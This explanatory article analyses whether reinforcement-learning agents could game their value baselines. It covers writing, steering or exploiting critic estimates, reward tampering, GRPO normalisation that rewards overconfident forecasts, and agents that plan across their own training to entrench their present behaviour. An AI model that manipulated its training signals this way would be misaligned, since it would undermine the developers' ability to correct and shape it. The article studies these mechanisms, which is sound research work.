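# Could learning agents game their own value baselines to inflate advantage signals?

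## Advantages, baselines and what gaming them would mean

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and improves its behaviour by trial and error in response to numerical rewards. Many methods subtract the reward the agent expected from the reward it received and learn from the difference, so a result counts as good only if it is better than expected. Economists have used similar comparisons to model consumers and workers, whose satisfaction or pay depends on how an outcome compares with an expectation or a target. In all these cases, a lower expectation makes the same outcome look better. This raises the question of whether a learner could gain by shifting its own expectation, or by seeking out situations where the expectation is already wrong.

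### Returns, values and advantages

At each step the agent starts in a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network.

For example, a delivery agent might reach a fork in the road. The side road gives an immediate reward of 13 and ends the trip. The highway gives no immediate reward and is equally likely to lead to a clear stretch, where the next step gives a reward of 20, or a jam, where the next step gives 0. The trip then ends. The agent's policy is to pick each road half the time.

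The return is the total reward from a point onward, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a trip on the clear highway returns 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, a trip into the jam returns 0, and the side road returns 13. The standard goal is to find a policy that maximises the expected return (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026).

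Two averages of the return do most of the work from here on. The value of a state, V(s), is the average return from that state under the current policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the average return if the agent takes action a first and follows its policy afterwards. At the fork, Q is 13 for the side road and 9 for the highway (half of 18 plus half of 0), and V is the average of the two, 11. The advantage of an action is the difference:

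A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

So the side road has an advantage of +2 and the highway −2. Weighted by how often the policy takes each road, these sum to zero. This is true for any policy, because V is the weighted average of the Qs. An agent that always takes the side road, the best choice here, has an average advantage of 0, and so does an agent that always takes the highway. The true advantage ranks actions against each other but doesn't measure how well the agent is doing overall.

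In practice the true value V is unknown, so a second learned model, the critic, produces an estimate, written here as v(s). According to OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial on policy optimisation, most implementations train the critic alongside the policy by minimising the squared difference between v(s) and the observed return.

The estimate then serves as a baseline. In policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters directly, the direction of each update is the average of

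∇ log π(a | s) × (G − b(s))

The first factor is the change in parameters that would make the chosen action more probable. The second sets how far to move and in which direction. The baseline, b(s), can be any number that depends only on the state. Subtracting it doesn't change the average update, and a good choice of baseline makes individual updates much less noisy. OpenAI's intuition for using the value as the baseline is that a result that matches the expectation should not change the policy.

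The same scheme applies to language models. In Yang and colleagues' description, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), the reward usually arrives once at the end, and γ is commonly 1. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, describe the two main designs. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) keeps a critic alongside the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the critic, which saves memory, and uses the average score of several attempts at the same prompt as its baseline.

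### The advantage as an expected prediction error

An agent need not wait for the end of a trip to compare outcome with expectation. After one step it can compute the prediction error, also called the temporal difference error:

δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s)

Here s′ is the next state, and the critic's estimate of its value replaces all the rewards still to come, which is called bootstrapping. With correct estimates (11 at the fork, 20 on the clear stretch, 0 in the jam and 0 after a trip ends), the side road gives 13 − 11 = +2. The highway gives 0.9 × 20 − 11 = +7 when clear and 0 − 11 = −11 when jammed, which averages −2. The +2 and −2 are the same advantages as before.

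The match is general. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) states it, and *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) writes out the derivation, which takes one line. If v = V, then

E[δ | s, a] = E[r + γV(s′) | s, a] − V(s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = A(s, a)

The middle step holds because Q is defined as the average reward plus the average discounted value of the next state. The identity holds only on average. A single clear run on the highway gives a prediction error of +7, the largest in the example, even though the highway is the worse choice.

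It also depends on correct estimates. Suppose the critic overrates the jam and puts its value at 10 instead of 0. Driving into the jam now gives 0.9 × 10 − 11 = −2 instead of −11, the highway's average rises to +2.5, and it overtakes the side road. The trouble lies in the bootstrapping, and a longer look ahead reduces it. Generalized advantage estimation, the method that gave the 2015 paper its title, adds up successive prediction errors with shrinking weights:

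δ₁ + γλδ₂ + (γλ)²δ₃ + …

The setting λ runs from 0 to 1. In the jam, the second prediction error is 0 − 10 = −10, since the predicted 10 never arrives. At λ = 0 the agent counts only the first error, −2. At λ = 0.5 the total is −6.5, and at λ = 1 it is −11, the correct figure, because the false estimate is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The total at λ = 1 is the full return minus v at the starting state. No value of λ removes an error in that starting estimate. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that small values of λ rely more on the critic and large values more on the sampled rewards, which are noisier.

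### Writing, steering and exploiting

An agent games its baseline when it raises the measured advantage, or the measured surprise, without getting a better outcome. There are three ways to do this, and they differ in what they require and what the agent gives up by using them.

An agent could lower its baseline directly. Setting v at the fork to 5 makes the average advantage +8 for the side road and +4 for the highway, and raises the measured advantage of every trip by 6. The agent loses no reward by doing this, but it needs some way to change v, whether by editing the memory that stores it or through an update rule that affects it.

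The agent could also leave the learning rule alone and steer the experience that feeds it. Suppose it takes the highway every time for a while. The critic settles at 9, which is accurate only while that habit lasts. When the agent switches, the side road's measured advantage is +4, twice what it was before, until the critic catches up. But each highway trip returns 4 less on average than the side road would, a loss that the agent would avoid by writing directly.

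An agent can exploit errors already in the critic's value estimates without changing any of them. The overrated jam is an example, since the agent only has to go where the critic is wrong. The gain lasts as long as the error does, and an ordinary critic gradually reduces the error by training on what happens in the jam.

| Estimates in use | Side road | Highway, clear | Highway, jam | Highway, average |
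| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All correct | +2 | +7 | −11 | −2 |
| Fork written down to 5 | +8 | +13 | −5 | +4 |
| Fork steered down to 9 | +4 | +9 | −9 | 0 |
| Jam already overrated at 10 | +2 | +7 | −2 | +2.5 |

Lowering the estimate at the fork, whether by writing or by steering, raises the advantage of both roads by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 4. The error about the jam raises the advantage of only the road that leads there, which reverses the ranking.

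*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) draws similar distinctions for the reward itself. It separates an agent that rewrites the program computing its reward from one that influences the feedback used to train that program. It does not count collecting unintended reward from an untouched function as tampering. The parallel with baselines is close but imperfect. A designer usually wants the agent's behaviour to have no effect on the reward function, so any influence is suspect, whereas a value estimate is supposed to change with the agent's behaviour. Steering affects the estimate through the same channel as legitimate learning, which makes it harder to define and detect.

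### A weight on an update, or a goal

Whether inflating the advantage helps an agent depends on how the advantage is used. In a policy-gradient method, it is a weight that sizes one update and is then discarded. The code multiplies log-probabilities by these weights and calls the negative result a loss, but OpenAI warns practitioners that this quantity does not measure performance. It has the correct gradient at the current parameters, but after the first step it is no longer connected to performance and can fall towards minus infinity while the policy collapses. Likewise, a larger advantage means a larger step, not a more successful agent. The delivery agent's average return is 11 whether the critic's estimate at the fork is 11 or 5.

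An agent maximises an objective when it selects actions, or its designer selects policies, because they make some quantity large. Designers can build agents whose objective is prediction error, and *Subjective functions* (2025) studies such agents, but ordinary training does not give agents this objective.

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that training an agent on a signal generally will not make it pursue that signal, even when the signal is reward. On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, so an agent rewarded for putting away rubbish mostly acquires habits about rubbish. Paul Christiano objected in the comments that, at least in a system that understands the world well, a policy of choosing actions it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform one of trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour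 the reward-seeking policy over time. Turner restricted the essay to methods such as PPO that learn without a model of the environment, and had not yet analysed the use of these methods on pretrained language models.

The dispute matters less for baselines than it may seem. Christiano's argument concerns policies that earn more reward, and lowering the baseline doesn't increase reward. But updates depend on measured advantage, so if the critic overestimates the value of being in the jam, training strengthens the habit of taking the highway. This happens even if the policy has no representation of the critic and no aim of fooling it.

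Programmers also control which numbers an update may change. They hold a quantity constant by using its value without computing a gradient through it. JAX, a numerical library for machine learning, has a function for this that returns its input unchanged but makes differentiation treat it as a constant. JAX's *Higher-order derivatives* uses the critic's own update as the example. On a clear run on the highway, the prediction error is 0.9 × 20 − 11 = 7. The critic could shrink this error by raising its estimate at the fork or by lowering its estimate for the clear stretch. Lowering the estimate for the clear stretch would be wrong, since that stretch really does yield 20, so the update holds that estimate constant and changes only the one at the fork. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that such methods count the effect of a change on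 the estimate "but ignore its effect on the target". However, *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) notes that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any fixed objective, and that it can oscillate or diverge when a network approximates the values.

The policy's update normally treats the advantage as a constant too. The program computes it beforehand from a frozen copy of the critic. If the gradient ran through the advantage, the optimiser could improve its objective by changing v at the fork, without changing the driving.

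### Incentive, capacity and drift

Holding the baseline constant blocks one way for the agent to influence it. But the policy still generates the trips from which the critic learns, so the agent can still affect its baseline through its actions. Whether it has any reason to do so is a separate question. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) split the question of whether an agent would use its decision to control a variable into whether control would be useful and whether it is possible. The first is incentive, meaning that the change would raise the quantity being maximised, and the second is capacity, meaning that the agent can bring the change about.

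The paper uses a diagram with arrows running from the agent's decision, through the things that decision affects, to the agent's utility, meaning whatever the agent maximises. What the paper calls an instrumental control incentive can exist for a variable X only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision to X and on to utility. Such a chain shows that an incentive is possible but doesn't prove that one exists.

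In the fork example, the agent's choice of road has an arrow to the critic's estimate, because the critic will learn from the trip. If the agent maximises the reward from the current trip, the estimate has no arrow to that reward, so the agent has the capacity to influence the estimate but no incentive to do so. If its utility is instead the sum of its measured advantages, the estimate also has an arrow to utility, which gives the agent an incentive. An agent that planned across its own training would be an intermediate case. The estimate shapes later updates, which shape later driving, so the agent could have a reason to influence its baseline to change what it learns, even if it placed no value on a low estimate itself.

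The reverse, incentive without capacity, is also common. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) cites an older measure of such incentives from decision analysis, the most a decision maker would pay "a hypothetical wizard" to set an uncertain variable. A farmer would pay for rain, but this doesn't help predict what the farmer will do, so the paper reserves the term "incentive to control" for variables the agent can influence.

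The baseline can also drift, which means it moves or goes wrong without anyone aiming for that. If a new critic outputs 0 everywhere, a full return of either 13 or 18 at the fork produces a large positive advantage. A policy that improves faster than its critic can follow will also have positive advantages for a while. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) point out that an agent with no incentive to influence some part of the world may still change it systematically, as a side effect of pursuing something else. Their remedy, removing the incentive, therefore makes an agent safe only where such accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare such cases to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right spots but withstands any amount of fumbling.

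If a baseline falls, or advantages rise while returns stay flat, that alone does not show that the agent gamed anything. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) separates two questions: whether an optimal policy would benefit from controlling a variable, and whether that benefit is among the reasons the agent chose its policy.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish hidden incentives from revealed ones. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed if a learner with ample capacity and experience would come to act on it at above-chance rates, and hidden otherwise. Changing the training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive even if the reward stays the same. Suppose an outer process trains many delivery agents, keeps some and discards the rest. If it keeps those with the highest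 average return, deliberate highway driving makes an agent less likely to be kept. If it keeps those with the highest measured advantage in the latest round, agents that drove badly beforehand are more likely to be kept, even though no gradient passed through a baseline.

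## Lowering the baseline in policy gradient training

Subtracting a baseline leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action the policy takes. The short proof of this also shows which baselines a policy could exploit.

### Why the baseline cancels

Take a single decision in which each action a earns a reward r(a). The policy's expected reward is

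J = Σ π(a) r(a)

Changing the policy's parameters changes the probabilities but not the rewards, so the gradient is

∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a)

The agent can't compute this sum, because it sees the reward of only the action it took. But ∇log π(a) equals ∇π(a) / π(a), so π(a) ∇log π(a) can replace ∇π(a):

∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a) = E[r(a) ∇log π(a)]

This is an average over actions drawn from the policy, so a single sampled action gives an unbiased estimate of it. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) credit this method, called REINFORCE, to a 1992 paper by Williams.

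Subtracting a baseline b from the reward subtracts E[b ∇log π(a)] from the average update. If b is the same for every action, it comes outside the sum:

E[b ∇log π(a)] = b Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = b Σ ∇π(a) = b ∇ Σ π(a) = b ∇1 = 0

The last steps hold because probabilities always add up to 1. Any change that raises some of them lowers others by the same total, so the same bonus for every action adds nothing to the expected policy gradient.

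When an episode has many steps, the argument applies at each state separately. In a given state, b(s) is the same number for every action, so its contribution to the gradient averages to zero. This holds whether the number is accurate, random or chosen by an adversary, as long as it doesn't depend on the action the policy then takes.

### Two actions and three baselines

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, one earning 1 and the other 0.5, and picks each half the time. A softmax policy stores a number called a logit for each action and makes the action's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. The derivative of log π(a) with respect to the better action's logit is 1 − π(better) when the policy picks the better action and −π(better) when it picks the worse one. In this example the derivative is +0.5 or −0.5, and multiplying it by the advantage gives the update to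 that logit.

| Baseline | Advantages (better, worse) | Update to better logit after better action | Update to better logit after worse action | Mean | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +1, +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.14 |
| 0.75 | +0.25, −0.25 | +0.125 | +0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| −10 | +11, +10.5 | +5.5 | −5.25 | 0.125 | 28.9 |

With a baseline of −10, every advantage is large and positive, but the mean update is still 0.125. Only the noise changes. The agent would have to average about 1,850 samples to shrink the standard error to the size of the mean, compared with 9 samples with a baseline of 0.

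The same holds across batches. An agent that does badly in one batch faces a lower baseline in the next, but the average update in that next batch is still the gradient of expected reward at the current policy. The agent therefore gains nothing in this setting by holding back to lower a later baseline.

### A low baseline makes the policy repeat itself

The proof concerns the average of a single update. Training is a long series of updates in which each sampled action changes what the policy samples next, so the baseline can affect the result.

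In the example, suppose the learning rate is 1, the baseline is −10 and the policy happens to pick the worse action first. The worse action's logit rises by 5.25 and the better action's falls by 5.25, so the better action's probability drops to about 0.00003. The mean update still favours the better action, but is about 9,000 times smaller than before. If the policy had picked the better action first, that action's probability would have risen to nearly 1.

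A low baseline makes most advantages positive, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just did, which *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) calls committal behaviour. A high baseline makes most advantages negative, so the policy moves away from its recent actions and keeps exploring. To separate this effect from noise, Chung, Thomas and colleagues added a constant to the minimum-variance baseline in some runs and subtracted it in others, which gives both sets of runs equal variance. On a problem with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, all 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, while some with the lower baseline settled on the second best.

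Those runs used the natural policy gradient, a variant that, for a softmax policy, divides each update by the probability of the chosen action. Chung and colleagues proved that a fixed negative baseline can permanently trap the policy under this variant. When two actions were worth 1 and 0 and the baseline was −1, the share of runs that ended on the worse action rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as the step size increased. They also proved that the ordinary gradient eventually reaches the better action, though in practice it may stay stuck for a long time. Drawing actions from a separate policy that keeps trying every action, and reweighting the updates to correct for the difference, removes the trap for any bounded baseline.

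Mei, Szepesvári and colleagues later proved in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) that, with suitable step sizes, using the policy's true value as the baseline is enough to make the natural gradient converge to the best action. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without this baseline, so they conclude that the baseline helps by making updates less aggressive.

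Lowering the baseline doesn't help an agent that wants reward, since a policy stuck on the worse action gets less reward. It could help an agent that planned across its own training and wanted to keep its present behaviour, because a low baseline entrenches whatever the agent is already doing.

### Baselines that depend on the action

If the baseline differs between actions, it can't come outside the sum. The average update then becomes the gradient of

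Σ π(a) [r(a) − b(a)]

with b held constant, exactly as if the programmer had changed the reward of each action to r(a) − b(a). Give the better action a baseline of 0.75 and the worse one a baseline of 0. Their advantages are now 0.25 and 0.5, the mean update to the better action's logit is −0.0625, and training moves towards the worse action. This is a real opening for exploitation: lowering the baseline of one action alone has the same effect as paying a bonus for it.

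In language models the dependence can be less obvious. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, study critics that see information hidden from the policy. They show that the average update is unchanged if the extra information is independent of the next token, given the text so far. A reference solution and the scores of other responses to the same prompt meet this condition, but the rest of the response being judged and its own score do not.

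Suppose a critic broke this rule and used the whole response to set the baseline for each word. Ending a response with "this is probably wrong" might lower the baseline throughout, and training would reinforce the disclaimer even though it didn't raise the score. With a permitted critic, the disclaimer lowers only the baselines for the words that come after it. Those words get larger advantages, but any other words the model could have written at that point would have got the same increase, so it cancels out. The baseline for each word of the disclaimer itself depends only on the text before that word. As long as the advantage uses the full return, a model can't gain reinforcement by lowering its critic's estimates.

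### The group mean

GRPO's baseline, the average score of several attempts at a prompt, breaks the condition in a small way. Each attempt's own score is part of the average, so the baseline depends partly on the action it judges. With G attempts, a little algebra separates the attempt's own score from the rest:

rᵢ − mean of all G = (G − 1)/G × (rᵢ − mean of the other G − 1)

The mean score of the other attempts doesn't depend on attempt i, so it meets the proof's condition. Including the attempt's own score in the baseline therefore only multiplies the update by (G − 1)/G, which is one half for two attempts and 15/16 for sixteen. A larger learning rate makes up the difference. A variant called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) uses the other attempts' mean score as the baseline.

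The policy cannot exploit a group-mean baseline, because differences from a mean always add up to zero, whatever the pattern of successes and failures. A deliberately bad attempt would raise the advantages of the other attempts in its group, but its own advantage would fall by as much as theirs rose in total.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

The original GRPO also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This rescales the advantage, and the effect depends on the kind of reward.

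When an answer is simply right or wrong, the division does little harm. If p is the probability of a right answer, the standard deviation of the score is √(p(1 − p)). In the limit of large groups, dividing the gradient of p by this quantity gives

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

Davis and Recht showed that GRPO follows the gradient of the arcsine of the square root of p, the probability of a correct answer, instead of the gradient of p. The arcsine expression rises whenever p does, so both objectives have the same best policy on a single prompt. For finite groups, *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that the expected GRPO update on a prompt, counting only groups with both right and wrong answers, is the ideal gradient times a factor that depends on p.

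The factor does matter when training covers many prompts. In the large-group limit it is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01 or 0.99, so prompts that the model almost always fails or almost always solves count about five times as much as evenly split ones. A model too limited to master every prompt may therefore trade them off differently, but no prompt rewards it for answering wrongly.

The division causes serious problems when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose a model must forecast an event whose true probability is 70%, and it answers 0.7 or 0.9 equally often. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the outcome that occurred.

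| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for answering 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| Reward for answering 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| Normalised advantage of 0.9 | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

The honest answer, 0.7, has the higher average reward. But GRPO scores every attempt in a group against the same outcome, then divides by the spread of the group's scores. In a group split evenly between the two answers, 0.9 gets an advantage of +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't, so its average advantage is +0.4. Dividing by the spread shrinks the large, rare penalty to the size of the small, frequent gain, so training favours the overconfident answer.

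Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this effect in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They first trained a minimal model on simulated questions, with 99 possible answers from 0.01 to 0.99. Under GRPO, it learned to give the most extreme answer on the likelier side. Its calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies, was 0.239, compared with 0.002 for GRPO without the division. They then trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. The error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, while the share of predictions on the correct side of 50% hardly differed. The bias also reinforces itself, since an overconfident policy increases the difference in spread between the two outcomes, which further raises the apparent advantage of overconfidence.

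GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation comes closer to a gamed baseline than the other common departures from the proof. It lets the policy get a higher measured advantage without a better expected reward, and training pushes the policy to do so. Subtracting the group mean is harmless. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, therefore keeps the group mean and drops the division. It proves that the division shifts the forecast that training favours unless the scores have the same spread under every outcome.

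PPO and GRPO also clip updates that would change a probability too much, and the clipping depends on the sign of the advantage. The invariance proof therefore covers only the first gradient step on each batch. Bereket and Leskovec compared one step with ten, under loose and tight clipping, and got nearly identical forecasts, so clipping seems to matter little for this problem.

### Turner and Einhorn's objection

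Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn argue in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (2023) that a fluctuating baseline lets a single kind of reward reinforce an action without limit. In their example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The model starts with equal odds of choosing each word and a value estimate of 0. After each episode, the value estimate becomes the latest reward, and the update adds the advantage to the chosen word's logit.

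| Episode | Completion | Estimate before | Advantage | Probability of "wedding" after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | wedding | 0 | +1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | party | 1 | −0.5 | 0.82 |
| 3 | party | 0.5 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 4 | wedding | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.88 |

Each time the model outputs "party", the value estimate falls, so the next "wedding" again looks better than expected, even though the model has already been rewarded for it. The probability of "wedding" therefore tends to 1. Turner and Einhorn call this concentration on one output mode collapse. They object to it because they want a reward to provide a finite amount of feedback about a completion, and because a policy that collapses early may never discover a better output.

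One commenter replied that the oscillation comes from the learning rate of 1 in the value update and does not cause the collapse. Turner answered that their modified advantage settles at the same learning rate, so the oscillation did cause the collapse in this example.

One way to settle this is to remove the fluctuation and leave everything else alone. The invariance proof can't do it directly, because the toy rule changes only the chosen word's logit, whereas the softmax gradient also moves the other one. Writing w and p for the probabilities of "wedding" and "party", the average change in the gap between their logits under the toy rule is

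w(1 − b) − p(0.5 − b)

This contains b unless the two words are equally likely. With w = 0.2 and b = −10 it is −6.2, so under this rule a very low baseline does bias the average update, towards whichever word is already more common. (A natural-gradient rule also moves only the chosen logit. It divides by the word's probability, so the baseline shifts both logits equally on average and the average gap doesn't depend on it.)

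If b is the true value of the policy, w + 0.5p, the average change in the gap is w × p, which is what the softmax gradient gives. Turner and Einhorn's oscillating estimate equals the previous reward, whose average is also the true value as long as the policy changes slowly. The gap therefore grows at about the same average rate whether the baseline oscillates or is exact. Freezing the baseline at 0.75 makes the collapse faster because the gap then grows by 0.25 in every episode.

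So the objective, not the fluctuation, drives the policy towards certainty. A policy that always outputs "wedding" gets a reward of 1 and any mixture gets less, so a method that maximises expected reward will keep moving towards certainty. Mei and colleagues cite a proof that the exact softmax gradient also converges to an optimal policy, even though it involves no sampling and a baseline has no effect on it. Turner and Einhorn themselves note that ordinary policy gradients allow the same unlimited reinforcement.

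They are right that the reinforcement has no upper limit, but it slows sharply. Once "wedding" is well ahead, each switch to "party" and back adds 1 to the gap, and at a gap of 10 the model outputs "party" only about once in 22,000 episodes.

### The action-conditioned variant

Their remedy is to compare each reward with the value estimate for the action taken, q(s, a), instead of the estimate for the state:

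A*(s, a) = E[r + γv(s′)] − q(s, a)

They call it the action-conditioned TD error, or ACTDE. In the example, the first "wedding" has an advantage of 1 and the first "party" an advantage of 0.5. After that, both estimates are correct, so every advantage is 0 and learning stops. By then, each word's logit has increased by exactly its reward, which puts the probability of "wedding" at about 62%.

This baseline is meant to change what the policy learns, and it does so because it depends on the action. If training starts from a policy π₀, the resulting policy is proportional to π₀(a) exp(r(a)). A widely used objective, which maximises reward minus a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty for moving away from a reference policy, has an optimum of the same form. That optimum is proportional to the reference probability times exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty (*Why does Reverse KL encourage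 mode collapse in RL?*, 2026). In this simple setting, ACTDE therefore reaches the same policy as a KL penalty of strength 1 with π₀ as the reference.

A finite gap can still be huge. With rewards of 10 and 11, ACTDE gives probabilities of 27% and 73%, but with rewards of 10 and 100, the lower-reward action would have a probability of around 10⁻³⁹. KL penalties have a similar limit. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that when the penalty is weak, the policy that maximizes the objective can itself be collapsed.

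The variant also lets an agent gain reinforcement by lowering its baseline in a way that the ordinary baseline prevents. With a learning rate of 1, each advantage is the new estimate for an action minus the old one. Over many episodes these differences sum to the last estimate minus the first, so the total reinforcement is finite. An agent that lowered the estimate through bad experiences would first receive negative advantages and would gain nothing overall. But if something reset the estimate for "wedding" to 0 directly, the next "wedding" would add another full point to its logit, and repeated resets would bring back the unlimited reinforcement that ACTDE was meant to prevent.

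Einhorn tested the variant on a small transformer that plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, where the best strategy is to alternate between cooperating and defecting. Models trained with PPO learned to alternate immediately and kept doing so. Models trained with ACTDE also alternated with high probability at first, but slowly drifted towards more mixed behaviour, and results varied between runs. Turner and Einhorn suspect that the models eventually choose at random, which would mean that training gradually undoes what they learned. The results also depended on implementation details such as whether the advantages were normalised. Turner later thought that reinforcement learning from human feedback was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had believed when he wrote the argument.

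Earlier work used action-dependent baselines to reduce noise, without meaning to change the learned policy. A commenter on the post recalls that one such method, Q-Prop, added a correction term to cancel the bias. According to the commenter, a later paper traced Q-Prop's apparent benefit to a bug that rescaled the advantages but not the correction term.

### Baselines in use in 2026

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that group-mean baselines have dominated open-source training of language models since the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did well with GRPO. Developers cited lower memory use, simpler code and the unreliability of critics' value estimates. Some versions still divide by the standard deviation, but others, such as Dr. GRPO, do not.

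Critics have since partly come back into use. Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and found that the better choice depends on how many attempts go into each update. A critic reduces the number of samples needed, so it helps most when samples are scarce. On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 attempts per update, while GRPO tied or led with 1,024 or more. On longer tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 and 512 attempts and tied with GRPO at 2,048.

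In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a critic using one response per prompt. It matched or beat a group mean over 16 responses, with the same total number of responses. They restricted the critic's estimates to the range of possible rewards, so with rewards between 0 and 1, the baseline cannot be −10. They also stopped normalising advantages across each batch. Advantages should shrink towards zero as a policy approaches its best performance, but dividing them by their spread scales the remaining noise back up to full size.

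Venkatraman and colleagues combine the two kinds of baseline in a method called TETHER, which starts from the mean of the other attempts and shifts weight to the critic as the critic's predictions improve. A weight fitted on a response's own score would make the baseline depend on the action, so TETHER computes each batch's advantages using a weight fitted on the previous batch.

TETHER uses the critic's estimate only as a baseline to subtract from the full return, so the critic's errors add noise but no bias. Many PPO systems also bootstrap from the critic's estimates of later states, and the invariance proof does not cover errors in those estimates.

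## Actors that exploit their critic's errors

A bootstrapped advantage uses the critic's estimates in two places:

A = r + γv(s′) − v(s)

An error in v(s) shifts every action's advantage equally and cancels out of the average update, so a policy doesn't benefit when the critic underrates its current state. But overrating a next state s′ by e adds γe to the advantage of only the actions that lead there, so the policy can benefit from that error by favoring those actions.

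One step later, the agent is in the overrated state, where its prediction error is too low by e. This lowers the advantage of every action in that state equally, so it doesn't discourage any action relative to the others. With one-step advantages, it also doesn't lower the advantage of the action that led to that state.

Generalized advantage estimation passes part of the correction back. An error e in the estimate of the state k steps ahead changes the current advantage by

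(1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹γᵏe

When λ is between 0 and 1, the weight on each of the critic's errors can be small while the total is large. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, an error about the next state has a weight of 0.05. But if the critic overrates every state for the next 100 steps, the weights add up to 0.99. A high λ therefore limits the effect of isolated errors but not of a lasting one, such as a critic that overrates any text written in a confident style.

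### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the critic's estimate of each has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is about 1.54 too high on average. This average error is 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred. An agent that chooses the action with the highest estimate chooses it partly for its error. *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (2025) uses Jensen's inequality to derive the general result that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages.

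Bootstrapping then spreads the error. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, moves each estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. An inflated maximum raises the estimate for the state before it, which in turn raises the one before that. If every state offers ten equal actions and each update brings fresh errors of the same size, the average bias B settles where

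B = γ(B + 1.54)

This gives a bias of 13.9 at γ = 0.9 and 152 at γ = 0.99, from errors that started out averaging zero.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993) analyzed this bias in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. They showed that if the value estimates of n equally good actions have errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the highest estimate is too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. Under worst-case assumptions, they expected Q-learning to fail once ε exceeded about 0.009 in a task with five actions at each step and a goal worth 1 that is 60 steps away. In their simulated robot-navigation task, where the top reward was 1, one type of network often learned values that were too high by 10 or more.

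*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) proposed keeping two sets of value estimates, one to pick the action and the other to supply its value. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the error that made an action look attractive doesn't enter the training target. The method can instead underestimate the best action's value, because it may pick a different action.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, found the same overestimation bias in actor-critic methods, where the policy (the actor) moves gradually towards higher estimates instead of taking an explicit maximum. Their proof compares two small updates to the same policy, one guided by the critic and the other by the true values. The critic-guided policy's estimated value is at least as high as the other policy's, but its true value is no higher. So if the critic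 doesn't underestimate the other policy, it can't underestimate the critic-guided one and will generally overestimate it. They also measured the effect in two simulated locomotion tasks by comparing the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the returns of 1,000 episodes. The estimates from DDPG, a leading method at the time, were clearly too high.

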